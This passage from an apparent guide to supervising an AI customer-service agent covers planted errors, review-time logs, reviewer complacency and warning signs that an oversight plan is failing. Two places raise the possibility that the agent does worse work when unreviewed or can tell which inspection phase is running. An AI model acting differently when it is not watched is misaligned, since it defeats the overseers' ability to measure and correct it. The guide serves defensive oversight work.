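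The team can also use the catch rate on planted errors to correct its estimate of the agent's defect rate. If reviewers catch 80 percent of planted errors and find defects in 2 percent of real tasks, the true rate is probably nearer 2.5 percent. This assumes that planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, so a team should not plant only obvious errors.

The log of review times provides a check between tests. Hsu and colleagues recommend watching how long approvals take and how often the reviewer edits or rejects what the agent proposes. If the logs consistently show automatic approval, they would classify the agent as one that in practice works largely unsupervised. A reviewer whose average review time falls from 12 minutes to two may have become faster, but is more likely to have stopped checking the customer's account. The risk grows as the agent improves. Passi and Singh argue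 that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. At a 1 percent defect rate, a reviewer in the sampling phase sees about one real defect a week, so the five errors planted each week give the reviewer more to find.

### Signs that the plan is failing

A long period without reported defects can be a bad sign. If the defect rate is 1 percent, the chance of 400 clean samples in a row, or about four weeks' worth, is less than 2 percent. Either the defect rate has fallen below 1 percent or the reviewer has stopped noticing defects. Before it considers sampling less, the team should plant errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

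Customer complaints provide an outside check on the running estimate of missed defects. If that estimate is 54 for the quarter but 80 customers complain with good reason about replies that nobody reviewed, the plan is missing far more defects than it should, especially since many customers who get a bad reply never complain. The team should first check the replies that drew complaints against the acceptance criteria. If the replies meet the criteria, the criteria leave out something that customers care about. If the replies fail, the reviewers are probably missing defects, or the agent is doing worse work when nobody is reviewing it.

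Other signs show up in the log or the queue:

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The queue grows even during sampling | Give the agent fewer tasks or add reviewers, since the plan has no lighter phase |
| Two reviewers often disagree about the same task | Rewrite the criterion they disagree on and restart full inspection |
| One reviewer passes far more tasks than the others | Have a colleague reread some of them without seeing the verdicts |
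| Samples fail much more often than full inspection would suggest | Look for an outside cause, then check whether the agent can tell which phase is running |
| Full inspection reaches its limit again soon after a repair | Assume the diagnosis was wrong, and keep the agent stopped until a test on the old failures succeeds |
| The agent spends most weeks in full inspection because of updates | Release changes less often and in groups |
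| Managers regularly override the phase or release held tasks | Stop quoting the AOQL, and add reviewers or reduce the agent's workload |

The same defect may also keep recurring while every metric stays within its limits. If an agent misreads the partial-refund rule twice a week, its defect rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, which the plan allows indefinitely. Reviewers will correct the cases they see, and the rest will go out uncorrected. Somebody should read the logged defects every week, look for repeats, and fix the instruction or tool that causes them, even though the fix will send the agent back to full inspection.
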